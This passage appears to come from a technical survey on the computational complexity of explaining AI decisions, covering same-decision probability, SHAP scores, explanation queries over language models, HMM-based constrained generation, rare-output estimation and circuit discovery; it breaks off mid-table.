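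SDP = Σₕ [Pr(d | h, e) ≥ T] · Pr(h | e)

The square brackets equal 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. In the refusal example with T = 1/2, the decision is to blame a safety rule, which is the cause with probability 0.6. The decision stays the same if D is a, b or c, so the SDP is also 0.6. The two probabilities are equal only because D completely determines the cause. Kwisthout points out that for a two-way decision with a threshold of 1/2, the SDP is 1 exactly when the decision is MAP-independent of the hidden variables.

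Chen and colleagues use an intrusion detector with four sensors to show how the SDP can differ from ordinary confidence. The detector raises an alarm if the probability of an intrusion is at least 0.55. Positive readings from the two weak sensors give a probability of 0.60, and positive readings from the two strong ones give 0.74, so either pair triggers the alarm. The SDP is 53 per cent for the weak pair but 100 per cent for the strong pair, because the weak sensors could never outweigh the strong ones.

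A larger margin above the threshold does not always mean a more stable decision. For two other versions of this network, with a threshold of 0.5, Chen and colleagues report the following:

| | Probability of intrusion | SDP |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.775 | 0.781 |
| Version 2 | 0.599 | 1 |

The SDP measures how stable a decision is, not how accurate it is. In the second version, there is still a 40 per cent chance that no intrusion has occurred, but reading the remaining sensors would not change the decision.

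The SDP can also be very sensitive to the threshold. With positive readings from the two weak sensors, one combination of the remaining readings gives an intrusion probability of 0.547, so lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.54 would raise the SDP from 53 to 76 per cent. *Same-Decision Probability*, a conference paper on robustness to changes in the threshold, uses its results to explain the decisions of Bayesian network classifiers.

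### Computing the same-decision probability

Darwiche notes that deciding whether the SDP exceeds a given number is PP^PP-complete. Each value of h requires a threshold test on a probability, which is itself a PP problem, and the SDP is the total probability of the values that pass.

Until 2013, the only exact way to compute the same-decision probability (SDP) was to enumerate every value of the hidden variables, which limited it to toy examples. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2013) gave the first alternative in *An Exact Algorithm for Computing the Same-Decision Probability*. Their later tests included synthetic networks with up to 100 variables. They also analysed naive Bayes networks, for which computing the SDP is still NP-hard.

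Each threshold test on a naive Bayes network takes linear time, so the difficulty is in adding up the results. If the class has two values, each value of a hidden feature adds a fixed positive or negative amount to the log odds of the class. The decision stays the same if the total is above a target. For the two weak sensors, the log odds of an intrusion start at 0.401. A positive reading from the third sensor adds 0.405 and a negative one from the fourth subtracts 0.619, which leaves 0.188, just short of the required 0.201. With many features, finding exactly which combinations exceed the target resembles the partition problem that de Campos used in his hardness proof for polytrees.

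The SDP is much easier to approximate than to compute exactly. One can draw the class given the evidence, draw the hidden features given the class, and check whether the decision stays the same. After 10,000 draws, the fraction in which it does is within about one percentage point of the true SDP 95 per cent of the time. The hard computation is needed only to find the exact value or to compare the SDP with a threshold very close to it.

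If a user will ask many such questions about one classifier, it may be worth first compiling it into a decision diagram, as Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) do for naive Bayes classifiers in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. The diagram tests the features in a fixed order and merges branches that lead to the same later decisions. For n two-valued features, the number of nodes grows at most like 2^(n/2), which is about a million for 40 features, compared with a trillion possible inputs. Because the features are independent given the class, one pass through the diagram for each class value is enough to compute the SDP. However, Shih and colleagues prove that building the diagram is NP-hard.

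### Shapley values

MAP-independence and the SDP concern unobserved variables, but people explaining a classifier's decision usually want to divide the credit among features whose values are known. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

Suppose a user knows only the features in a set S of the input x. The value of S is the model's expected output given those features:

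v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S = x_S]

For a classifier that outputs 1 for the decision in question, this is the same probability that determines whether S is a δ-sufficient set. The SHAP score of feature i is the average amount by which learning i changes this value:

SHAP(i) = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The factorials give the fraction of orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i. A score is therefore an average over all possible orders of learning the features.

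The spam filter marks an email as spam if it has a suspicious link or an unknown sender. For an email with a link from a known sender, with all four kinds of email equally likely, there are two orders:

| Order of learning | Effect of the link | Effect of the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Link first | from 0.75 to 1: +0.25 | from 1 to 1: 0 |
| Sender first | from 0.50 to 1: +0.50 | from 0.75 to 0.50: −0.25 |
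| SHAP score | +0.375 | −0.125 |

The link counts towards the spam decision and the known sender counts against it. SHAP scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the expected output, which here is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. But the formula includes 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets for every feature, and each set requires an expected value.

### SHAP with independent features

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that when the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's expected output. One direction follows directly because subtracting the sum of the scores from f(x) gives the expected output.

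The other direction requires a way to avoid going through the sets one by one. Suppose one fixes each feature at its actual value with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise draws it from its usual distribution. The features are still independent, so the average output E_z[f] is an ordinary expected value with adjusted probabilities. It is also an average of v(S) over random sets S, which gives

(1 + z)ⁿ · E_z[f] = Σₖ zᵏ · vₖ

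where vₖ is the sum of v(S) over all sets of k features. For the spam filter with z = 1, the random email has a link with probability 3/4 and a known sender with probability 3/4. The filter accepts it only if it has no link and a known sender, so it marks the email as spam with probability 1 − 1/4 × 3/4 = 13/16. The left side is 4 × 13/16 = 3.25, and the right side is 0.75 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.25.

Repeating this for n + 1 values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine all the totals vₖ. The weights in the SHAP formula depend only on the size of S, so these totals are enough to score a feature. The algorithm computes the totals once with the feature fixed at its actual value and once with it fixed at the other value.

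With independent features, SHAP takes polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, binary decision diagrams and ensembles that sum their trees' outputs. It is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid activations and even for logistic regression, which applies σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) to a weighted sum of the features. When the weights are large, σ is close to a step from 0 to 1, so computing the expected output is close to counting the inputs whose weighted sum is positive. A developer can avoid this problem by explaining the weighted sum itself, which is a linear regression. The scores then describe the log odds of the decision instead of its probability.

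### How dependent features make SHAP hard

Real features are rarely independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing SHAP values under a naive Bayes distribution is NP-hard, even for a function that returns the value of one variable.

Suppose a filter marks an email as spam exactly when it has a suspicious link. Half of all emails have one. The sender is unknown in 80 per cent of emails with a link and 20 per cent of those without. For an email with a link and an unknown sender, v is 0.5 if nothing is known, 0.8 if only the sender's status is known, and 1 whenever the link is known. The sender's SHAP score is therefore (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15. The filter never checks the sender, but the score is above zero because an unknown sender makes a link more likely.

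With n features that each give some information about the link, almost every set S can have a different value. Bayes' rule gives

v(S) = σ(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), summing over the features i in S

for any S that does not include the link. Here w₀ is the log odds of a link before anything is known, and wᵢ is the amount that feature i adds. Any single v(S) is easy to compute, but the SHAP formula averages this function over exponentially many sets, which is the same kind of sum that makes logistic regression hard. If the features were independent, all the wᵢ would be zero and v(S) would be the same for every such set.

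The result also applies to Bayesian networks of bounded treewidth and decomposable probabilistic circuits, since both can represent naive Bayes distributions. Their structure makes marginals fast to compute, but not averages over all possible sets of evidence.

Computing SHAP scores remains hard when the distribution is a finite dataset. One pass through the rows gives any model's expected output, but v(S) is an average over only the rows that match the input on S, and each S may select different rows. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard, again for functions of a single feature. They conclude that no correction to TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for decision trees, could make it compute these scores exactly in polynomial time.

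### Three versions of the missing features

The difficulty comes from conditioning on the features in S, which means dividing by Pr(x_S), a number that changes with S. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares this definition, known as conditional SHAP, with two that avoid the division. Interventional SHAP draws the missing features at random, independently of the known ones, and baseline SHAP takes them from a fixed reference input. The table gives the scores for the filter that checks only for links, using an email from a known sender with no link as the reference.

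| Variant | Value of a set S | Link | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Average output over inputs that match x on S | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Interventional | Average output with S taken from x and the rest from a random input | 0.50 | 0 |
| Baseline | Output with S taken from x and the rest from the reference | 1 | 0 |

Conditional SHAP measures what a feature reveals about the output, whereas interventional and baseline SHAP measure how the model uses the feature. Switching variants to save computation therefore changes what is measured. The interventional and baseline versions may also run the model on combinations of features that never occur together. Practical programs such as TreeSHAP typically compute the interventional version.

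Marzouk and colleagues consider three types of distribution, given by independent features, finite datasets and hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each feature's value. Hidden Markov models include the other two types.

| Model to explain | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, hidden Markov model |
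|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, linear regression, or ensemble that adds up tree outputs | Polynomial time | Polynomial time for all three distributions | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Ensemble in which trees vote on a class | NP-hard | #P-hard even with independent features | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Recurrent neural network with ReLU activations | coNP-hard | NP-hard even with independent features | NP-hard | NP-hard |

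For the models in the first row, conditional SHAP is also NP-hard on a finite dataset. Interventional SHAP stays easy for a decision tree because, without the division, the algorithm can compute a result for each pair of leaf and dataset row, then add up the results. A mixture of x and a dataset row z reaches a given leaf only if certain features come from x and certain others from z, and the weights of all the sets that satisfy this add up to a simple fraction. For hidden Markov models, Marzouk and colleagues instead convert the tree into a weighted automaton, which reads the features in sequence and multiplies one matrix per feature, so that all the sums can be computed along the sequence.

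### Votes, averages and very small scores

An ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs is easy to explain because its SHAP scores are the sums of the individual trees' scores. This is not true of ensembles that vote, and Marzouk and colleagues prove, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that even baseline SHAP is NP-hard to compute for them.

For a formula with m clauses, the reduction uses m small trees, each of which votes yes if its clause is true and an additional feature equals 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote no, so the ensemble answers yes only if all of the first m trees do. Every feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the reference. A set S then represents the assignment that makes exactly the variables in S true, and the additional feature changes the answer only if this assignment satisfies the formula. The additional feature's score is therefore positive exactly when the formula has a solution.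 The hardness comes entirely from the number of sets, since no probability distribution is involved.

Marzouk and colleagues also consider a global version, which averages a feature's scores over all inputs. Computing this average takes polynomial time for the models in the first row of the table with the baseline and interventional variants. But positive and negative scores can cancel out. For the original spam filter, the link's scores on the four kinds of email are 0.375, −0.375, 0.125 and −0.125, so its average is zero even though the filter uses it.

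Random sampling can estimate the interventional and baseline scores of any model. For each sample, one picks a random order of the features, draws any missing values the variant requires, and records how much the output changes when the feature being scored takes its actual value. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, about 3,000 samples give an estimate within 0.05 of the true score with 95 per cent probability, regardless of the number of features.

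Sampling can rank the main influences on a decision, but it cannot show that a feature has no influence. In the voting ensemble, if a formula with 50 variables has a single solution, in which half of the variables are true, the additional feature's score is about 10⁻¹⁶. Sampling would almost certainly estimate that score as zero, even though the feature changes the classifier's answer on one input.

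## Explanation queries over language models

Explaining a classifier's decision requires a distribution over inputs, which someone has to choose or estimate. A language model is already a distribution over text, so an exact answer to a query about that text has no modelling error. The answer describes only the text, not the computation inside the network that produced it. These queries are hard to answer because an autoregressive model gives only the probabilities of later tokens given earlier ones.

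### Looking forward one token at a time

An autoregressive model can quickly give the probability of every possible next token, score a given token sequence and continue a given opening. All three need only the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

A query about a later token, when the tokens in between are unknown, requires summing the probabilities of all the ways to fill the gap. In *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) work out how quickly the amount of computation grows for a vocabulary of V tokens.

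| Query | Order of growth of the exact calculation |
|---|---|
| What is the next token? | Constant |
| Which token comes K steps from now? | V^(K−1) |
| Does token a first appear at step K? | (V − 1)^(K−1) |
| Does a appear exactly n times in K steps? | (K choose n) · (V − 1)^(K−n) |

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Finding the exact probability of a token four steps ahead means adding up the probabilities of about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ continuations.

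Variable elimination avoids such sums in a Bayesian network of low treewidth because many partial assignments lead to the same small table. This does not work in general for a neural language model, because its next-token probabilities can depend on the whole preceding text. Two openings that differ in a single early token may therefore have entirely different continuations.

### The most probable string and the strings of one length

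Complexity theory classifies problems whose inputs can grow, but a trained language model is fixed, so Pachet and Roy make the model part of the input. Each instance of their problem includes a description of an autoregressive model whose next-token probabilities can be computed exactly, as fractions, in polynomial time. Their theorems concern the hardest models that fit this definition and do not show that any particular trained model is one of them.

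To prove that finding the most probable complete string is NP-hard, they turn a formula φ with m variables into a model that generates text as follows:

1. It generates m tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Together they form a random assignment to the variables.
2. If the assignment satisfies φ, the next token is the "end" symbol.
3. Otherwise the model generates one of two filler tokens, each with probability 1/2, and then "end".

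Every next-token probability is easy to compute, since the only work is checking one assignment. For φ = x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃), which five of the eight assignments satisfy, the model can produce 11 strings:

| Type of string | Number of strings | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying assignment, end | 5 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Other assignment, filler, end | 6 | 1/16 | 3/8 |

The filler tokens halve the probability of each string with a failed assignment. So if φ has a solution, the most probable string contains a solution. If φ has no solution, every string has a filler token. An algorithm that finds the most probable string therefore solves SAT.

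The same model shows why it is hard to add up the probabilities of all strings of a given length. A string has exactly m tokens before "end" only if its assignment satisfies φ, so the total probability of these strings is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, here 5/8. Computing this total is #P-hard, even though the only condition on the strings is their length.

Exact sampling under such a condition is hard for the same reason. Suppose a user wants only strings of this length from the example model. Four of the five solutions have x₁ true, so the first token should be 1 with probability 4/5, but the model gives it probability 1/2. Correcting this requires knowing how many solutions follow each choice of first token. Pachet and Roy point out that a request for a line of exactly twelve syllables raises the same problem. Programs that impose such constraints on a language model usually reweight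 tokens locally, or generate several candidates and select among them. Their output may satisfy the constraint, but it is biased relative to exact conditioning.

### Which opening best accounts for a later token?

Suppose that token a appears at position t, and a user asks which first k tokens most probably led to it. The explained variables are the first k tokens, the evidence is the later one, and the tokens in between are summed out:

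argmax over x₁ … xₖ of Σ p(x₁ … xₜ₋₁, xₜ = a), summing over xₖ₊₁ … xₜ₋₁

This is a marginal MAP query. Pachet and Roy do not analyse it, but the following argument adapts their construction to show that it is NP^PP-hard.

Take an instance of E-MAJSAT, a formula φ(y, z) in which y has k variables and z has m. The model generates k + m random bits, the values of y followed by those of z. It then generates "true" if they satisfy φ and "false" if they do not, and ends the string. If f is the fraction of values of z that satisfy φ for a given y, then

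p(y, "true") = f / 2ᵏ

This is the same score as in the Bayesian network built from a formula, so deciding whether any opening scores above 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ again means solving E-MAJSAT. If the model's probabilities are binary fractions with polynomially many digits, a PP oracle can check any proposed opening, so the threshold version of the query is NP^PP-complete.

For φ = x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) with k = 1, the best opening for the verdict "true" is "1", which scores 1/2, while "0" scores 1/8, as in the network. A model can generate text from left to right with very little computation even when finding the most probable opening for a given verdict is as hard as marginal MAP in an arbitrary Bayesian network.

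If the later token comes directly after the opening, no sum is needed, so any candidate is quick to score and the threshold version is in NP. Each unknown token in between multiplies the number of terms by the size of the vocabulary, so a gap of two tokens in GPT-2 gives 2.5 billion terms per candidate.

### Reasoning traces and answers

Many language models generate a reasoning trace, such as a derivation or a plan, before they give an answer. A user may ask which intermediate text best accounts for the answer. If this means the whole trace, the query maximises the joint probability of trace and answer and sums out nothing. Finding the best trace is still a hard search, and the result can depend on wording. If one argument has ten paraphrases, they divide its probability among them, so the query may instead select an argument with only one natural phrasing. The three rules divided the probability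 of "safety rule" in the same way in the refusal example.

If the user wants only the first step of the reasoning, the query has the form of the prefix query above, with a sum over every way the rest of the trace could go. The same is true of a question about content, such as whether the model used algebra or trial and error. Even if there are only two candidates to compare, the score of each is a sum over every trace that fits the description.

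Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, study the query in the opposite direction, which sums out the traces and maximises over answers. For a prompt x, the support for an answer a is

m(a | x) = Σ over traces z of p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

A common approximation, called self-consistency, samples several traces and returns the most frequent answer. This works well for numerical answers but poorly for programs or proofs, where two correct answers are rarely identical.

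An existing alternative, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete output to a power and rescales, which makes probable outputs even more probable. Arzhantsev and colleagues argue that it applies the power to the wrong quantity. Suppose three traces lead to the answer 12, each with probability 0.2, and one leads to 15 with probability 0.4. Squaring the probability of each complete output gives a total of 0.12 for 12 and 0.16 for 15, so after rescaling 15 becomes the more probable answer, at 57 per cent. Squaring the total probability of each answer instead gives 0.36 for 12 and 0.16 for 15, so 12 has a probability of 69 per cent. As the power grows, the second method approaches the marginal MAP answer.

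When the power is a whole number K, the K-th power of m(a | x) equals the expected product of the probabilities of a after K independently sampled traces. The algorithm therefore samples groups of traces and builds an answer from tokens that are probable after every trace in a group. Choosing each token exactly would require summing over every possible completion of the answer, so Arzhantsev and colleagues leave that term out. In their tests on small Qwen models, the method outperformed power sampling in mathematics and coding and ran up to 38 times faster on problems with long reasoning. Majority voting remained competitive in mathematics.

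### One string, many tokenisations

Even the probability of a given piece of text is a sum over all the ways of splitting that text into tokens. A tokeniser uses one standard, or canonical, split, but its vocabulary usually allows others. Under the tokeniser of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the word "Tokens" normally becomes "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" represent the same text. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 tokenisations of this word and more than 10²⁶⁷ of their paper's abstract.

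They prove that the threshold version of finding the most likely tokenisation is NP-complete and that computing the sum is #P-hard. Their proof encodes each variable of a formula as the letters "abc", which the vocabulary can split only as "a" and "bc" (true) or as "ab" and "c" (false). Copies of the letter "d" follow, one per clause, and the model gives each "d" a high probability only if the earlier splits satisfy its clause. As in Pachet and Roy's theorems, the model is part of the input. But this proof does not need probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which the usual output layer of a language model cannot produce.

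In practice, summing over tokenisations makes little difference to the probability of most text. Geh and colleagues used branch and bound to look for tokenisations of one English sentence that were more probable than the canonical one, with a limit of one hour per search. The search time grew exponentially as they lengthened the sentence word by word, but no search found a more probable one. They also estimated the full sum for answers from a question-answering benchmark, and it was never meaningfully higher than the probability of the canonical tokenisation.

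For some rare words, the canonical tokenisation is not the most probable one. Gemma, an open model from Google, gives the canonical tokenisation of "tongueless" 47 per cent of the word's probability and the more natural split into "tongue" and "less" 52 per cent. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenisation has only 0.04 per cent and another has 99.5 per cent. Non-canonical tokens also become more common as models generate longer texts, mostly in code and in languages other than English.

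Geh and colleagues then let three models choose answers to multiple-choice questions by a sampled estimate of the sum instead of the canonical probability.

| Model | HellaSwag | SocialIQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 59.6 → 60.4 | 44.1 → 45.4 | 30.8 → 33.1 |
| Gemma (2B) | 54.7 → 55.8 | 48.7 → 48.9 | 30.2 → 31.0 |
| Mamba (130M) | 32.4 → 31.6 | 39.1 → 40.9 | 16.6 → 22.3 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. Eight of the nine rose, but with samples of 1,000 questions, several of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The gains also don't show that using the exact sum would improve accuracy, because they appeared at sample sizes tuned on separate questions, before the estimates had converged. With more samples, the estimates approach the canonical probability. For a query about an ordinary English answer, the probability of the canonical tokenisation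 is probably close enough to the exact sum.

### Visible and hidden Markov models

In a Markov chain, the next token depends only on the current one, so the most probable string of n tokens is easy to find by dynamic programming. At each position, the algorithm stores the most probable string so far that ends in each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. It then only has to extend these V strings, because only a string's last token affects what comes next. The running time is proportional to n · V². Summing probabilities at each step instead of taking the maximum gives the total probability of all strings that meet a simple condition.

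In a hidden Markov model, or HMM, each token instead depends only on an unobserved state, which depends only on the state before it:

q(x, z) = q(z₁) · q(x₁ | z₁) · ∏ₜ q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) · q(xₜ | zₜ), with t running from 2 to n

For a given string, dynamic programming finds the most probable path of hidden states by only maximising over paths, and the string's probability by only summing over them. Finding the most probable string requires both operations, because it maximises over strings and each string's probability is a sum over paths.

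The two-component mixture used earlier to explain determinism is an HMM for strings of one token. The most probable pairs of hidden state and token contain a or c and have probability 0.30 each, but the most probable token is b, with probability 0.40, because both states can produce it.

For longer strings, the problem is NP-hard. This follows from de Campos's theorem that it is NP-hard to find the most probable combination of feature values in a naive Bayes model with the class summed out. An HMM can reproduce such a model if its hidden state records the class and the position. The class never changes, the position advances by one at each step, and the token is the value of the feature at that position. The most probable string then gives the most probable combination of feature values.

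| Query | Markov chain | Hidden Markov model | Any autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a given token string | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Total probability of strings that end at a given length | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Most probable string of a given length | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Most probable opening, given a later token | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

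The entry in the bottom right corner relies on the adaptation above. For an HMM, the corresponding threshold problem is in NP because, given any proposed opening, one can sum out the hidden states and missing tokens in polynomial time.

### Hidden Markov models as substitutes

Sums over future text are easy to compute with HMMs, so researchers fit an HMM to a language model and run the difficult queries on the HMM instead. The approach began with GeLaTo, a system built to force GPT-2 to use given keywords, which *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, Ctrl-G, which handles a much wider range of constraints.

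Both systems generate text under a constraint α by applying Bayes' rule to each next token:

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, α) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · p(α | x₁ … xₜ)

The language model provides the first factor. The second factor is the probability that the finished text will satisfy α, which the HMM estimates.

Ctrl-G expresses the constraint as a finite automaton, a device with a few states that reads the text token by token and then accepts or rejects it. Requiring a phrase such as "gets cold" takes three states, one for no progress, one for having just read "gets", and one for having completed the phrase. The algorithm computes the probability of eventual acceptance for every combination of position, hidden state and automaton state. It starts at the last position and works backwards, computing each value as a weighted sum of the values one position later. For a text of n tokens, an automaton with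 m transitions and an HMM with h hidden states, generation takes time proportional to n · m · h².

*Norm-Q* (2025), a study of how to compress these models, uses an HMM of typical size, with 4,096 hidden states and 223 million parameters. It was trained on 200,000 sentences sampled from GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. For texts of 32 tokens and the three-state automaton, the backward pass computes about 393,000 probabilities instead of summing over about 10¹⁵⁰ strings. The HMM needs no retraining when the constraint changes.

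The automaton tracks the constraint exactly, so errors in the HMM can make the text less natural but cannot make it violate the constraint. On CommonGen, a benchmark in which models write sentences containing three to five given concepts, Ctrl-G satisfied the constraints every time. FUDGE, an earlier method that uses a trained classifier to look ahead, satisfied them 47 per cent of the time.

An accurate explanation needs more than this guarantee, because it depends on the probabilities themselves. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much context an HMM can lose. After a sentence about someone being fired, the paper's HMM made nearly the same predictions whether that person was a coach or an employee, although words like "season" should be much more likely for a coach. The paper also proves that with h hidden states,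 the earlier and later text can share at most log₂ h bits of information, however long the prompt, because everything the HMM retains about the earlier text passes through one hidden state. With 4,096 states, the limit is 12 bits.

Their own method, LTLA, uses the language model's internal representation of the prompt to estimate the hidden state, and uses the HMM only to look ahead. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 10 to 15 per cent overall and by 60 per cent for the next token. The limit of log₂ h bits still applies. When they used LTLA to steer GPT-2 Large away from toxic text, average toxicity fell from 0.254 to 0.015 and generation took 14 per cent longer. An ordinary HMM reached 0.016, so better prediction added little on this task.

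More recent work applies the same substitutes to reasoning. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes a training method, Ctrl-R, that uses an HMM to steer a model's reasoning traces towards chosen structures during reinforcement learning. As in the earlier work, the same HMM is used for every constraint.

The same calculations could help to explain an output. If an automaton can recognise refusals by a list of phrases, the HMM can estimate the probability of a refusal after every token, so a user could see where it rises sharply. The HMM can also score any proposed opening against a later token. It cannot efficiently find the best opening in the worst case, but the problem's complexity falls from NP^PP to NP. As with any approximate model, conditioning on a rare output can magnify small errors.

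Many properties of interest, such as toxicity or politeness, do not correspond to an automaton of manageable size. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) consider constraints that only a neural classifier can check. The sum is then difficult to compute because neither the language model nor the classifier breaks down into simple parts. Their method, SConE, samples one possible continuation and builds a simplified distribution around it, in which each token varies independently. It then approximates the classifier near the sample with a linear function, which makes the average score easy to compute. They report that the generated text satisfied constraints on toxicity, sentiment and topic with a probability above 95 per cent. But because the estimate is based on text near the sample, it could miss a very different continuation that also has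 the property.

### Estimating the probability of future events

One can also keep the original language model and estimate the sums by sampling. The simplest method generates many continuations and counts how often an event occurs. Boyd and colleagues improve on this with importance sampling, which draws continuations from a different distribution and weights them to correct for the difference.

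Suppose a user wants the probability that "refuse" first appears as the third token of a reply. The method forbids "refuse" at the first two positions and forces it at the third. If the model gave it probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 at these positions in one sample, the weight of the sample is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.036

The average weight over many samples is an unbiased estimate of the probability. Every sample contributes to this estimate, whereas simple counting would find the event only about once in 28 attempts if all samples had this weight. Boyd and colleagues used this method to estimate when a GPT-2 sentence would end, and it reduced the variance by a factor of six for the same amount of computation.

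Beam search keeps the most probable partial strings at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the strings it finds gives a lower bound on the answer. For events four tokens ahead in GPT-2, with roughly a thousand runs of the model per query, its median error was 82 per cent of the true value, compared with 13 per cent for importance sampling. Beam search did much better on a model of mobile app use, where a few sequences have most of the probability. A hybrid that adds up the probable strings exactly and samples the rest had the lowest error on all four of the smaller models tested.

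Those results cover up to 11 steps, and the reference values beyond four steps were estimates from much larger samples. Importance sampling's advantage over simple counting in estimating the distribution of the token at a given distance shrank as the distance grew. It also loses its advantage if an event depends on the whole text. In Pachet and Roy's construction, forcing the string to end after m bits gives a satisfying assignment a weight of 1 and any other assignment a weight of 0. If a formula with 50 variables has only one solution, a million samples will almost certainly all have weight 0.

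### Rare outputs over many prompts

A developer may instead want to know how often a model produces a dangerous output across all the prompts it might receive. The input is then random, and the output may be too rare to appear in any test. If it occurs once in a billion prompts, the chance of seeing it in a test of a million random prompts is 0.1 per cent. The 2024 paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares four methods for estimating the probability of outputs expected to occur less than once in the number of samples allowed.

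Two of them use importance sampling to choose prompts that are more likely to produce the output. Suppose that all the prompts behind a one-in-a-billion output belong to a group that makes up a millionth of all prompts. Within that group, the output occurs once in a thousand prompts, so 10,000 samples from it would contain about ten examples. Multiplying their frequency in the sample by a millionth estimates the overall probability. A developer can also look for what these prompts have in common to help explain the output.

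One of these methods uses the model's gradients to choose each token of the prompt independently. The other lets the tokens depend on each other, which requires Metropolis–Hastings, a slower form of sampling. Either estimate can be far too low if the search misses a group of prompts that also produces the output.

The remaining two methods, called activation extrapolation, fit a distribution to numbers the network computes internally on ordinary prompts, then extend it to values extreme enough to produce the rare output. They can give a positive estimate without any examples of the output, but its accuracy depends on whether the fitted distribution still holds far from the data.

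## How far worst-case hardness limits explanation in practice

The results on Bayesian networks, classifiers and language models may seem to imply that nobody can compute good explanations of real AI systems. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. An explanation is an exact answer to a query such as marginal MAP.
2. The query is hard in the worst case.
3. Real models resemble the worst case.
4. Approximation does not help.

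Many queries are provably hard in the worst case, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Whether the other premises hold depends on the purpose of the explanation and on the system.

### When an explanation has to be exact

Many explanations can tolerate small errors. A user who learns that a safety rule caused a refusal with probability 60 per cent would hardly care if the true figure were 59. Allowing a small margin also makes it easy to check whether a set of features is δ-sufficient, because fewer than a thousand random samples can be enough.

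Other claims are useful only if they are exactly true. Suppose a bank assures an applicant that her postcode could not have affected its decision. A single exception among all possible applications would make this false, and random sampling could easily miss it. The same goes for an auditor's claim that no shorter explanation exists.

Allowing a margin of error also removes only part of the difficulty, because finding a δ-sufficient set anywhere near the smallest size is still NP-hard. The first premise is false for many everyday explanations, but a user who accepts a less exact explanation may still face a hard search.

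### What a theorem about all networks implies for one network

Complexity theory describes how running time grows over an infinite family of inputs, so it gives no running time for a single trained network. A classifier with a fixed number of binary features has finitely many inputs, and a large enough table could store the answer to every query about them. Building the table may be impossible in practice, but no hardness theorem rules out a faster method for that classifier.

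Hardness proofs also tend to turn small formulas into large models. In one proof described earlier, a formula with 20 variables became a classifier with more than a million features. Anyone who knew the classifier's structure could still explain its decision by trying about a million assignments, which takes a computer seconds.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives a similar example with a trained model. The model classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values, and the task is to find the smallest set of blocks that always determines its prediction. If a Boolean circuit describes the model, checking whether even one input variable can be left out is coNP-complete in general. The digit classifier, however, is a decision tree, and each leaf has a set of allowed values for each block. A block is necessary if two leaves with different predictions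 share an allowed value for every other block. Comparing pairs of leaves therefore answers the question for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) inputs without checking each one.

Eleven blocks were enough to determine every prediction on 510 held-out images, but it took 15 to determine the classifier's prediction for every possible input. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that are indistinguishable using the smaller set but receive different predictions. So an explanation that is exact for the test data can be wrong for other inputs, even when the model is small and fully known.

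The audit was fast because the tree's structure was available and easy to use. A neural network can also be divided into regions where it behaves simply, but there may be too many regions to compare. A worst-case theorem is a reason to expect that no general method will work on every network, so someone has to find useful structure in each network and prove it is there.

### Searching for circuits inside a network

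Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by its internal computation. They often look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and their connections that produces some behaviour. These circuits are unrelated to probabilistic circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies the computational complexity of many circuit searches in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of successive layers of neurons. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain multi-layer perceptrons.

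A circuit is sufficient for an input if removing all the other neurons leaves the network's output unchanged. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, so finding a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons is in NP. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, checking it requires a second search, for an input on which the two differ.

| Question about the neurons | For given inputs | For all inputs |
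|---|---|---|
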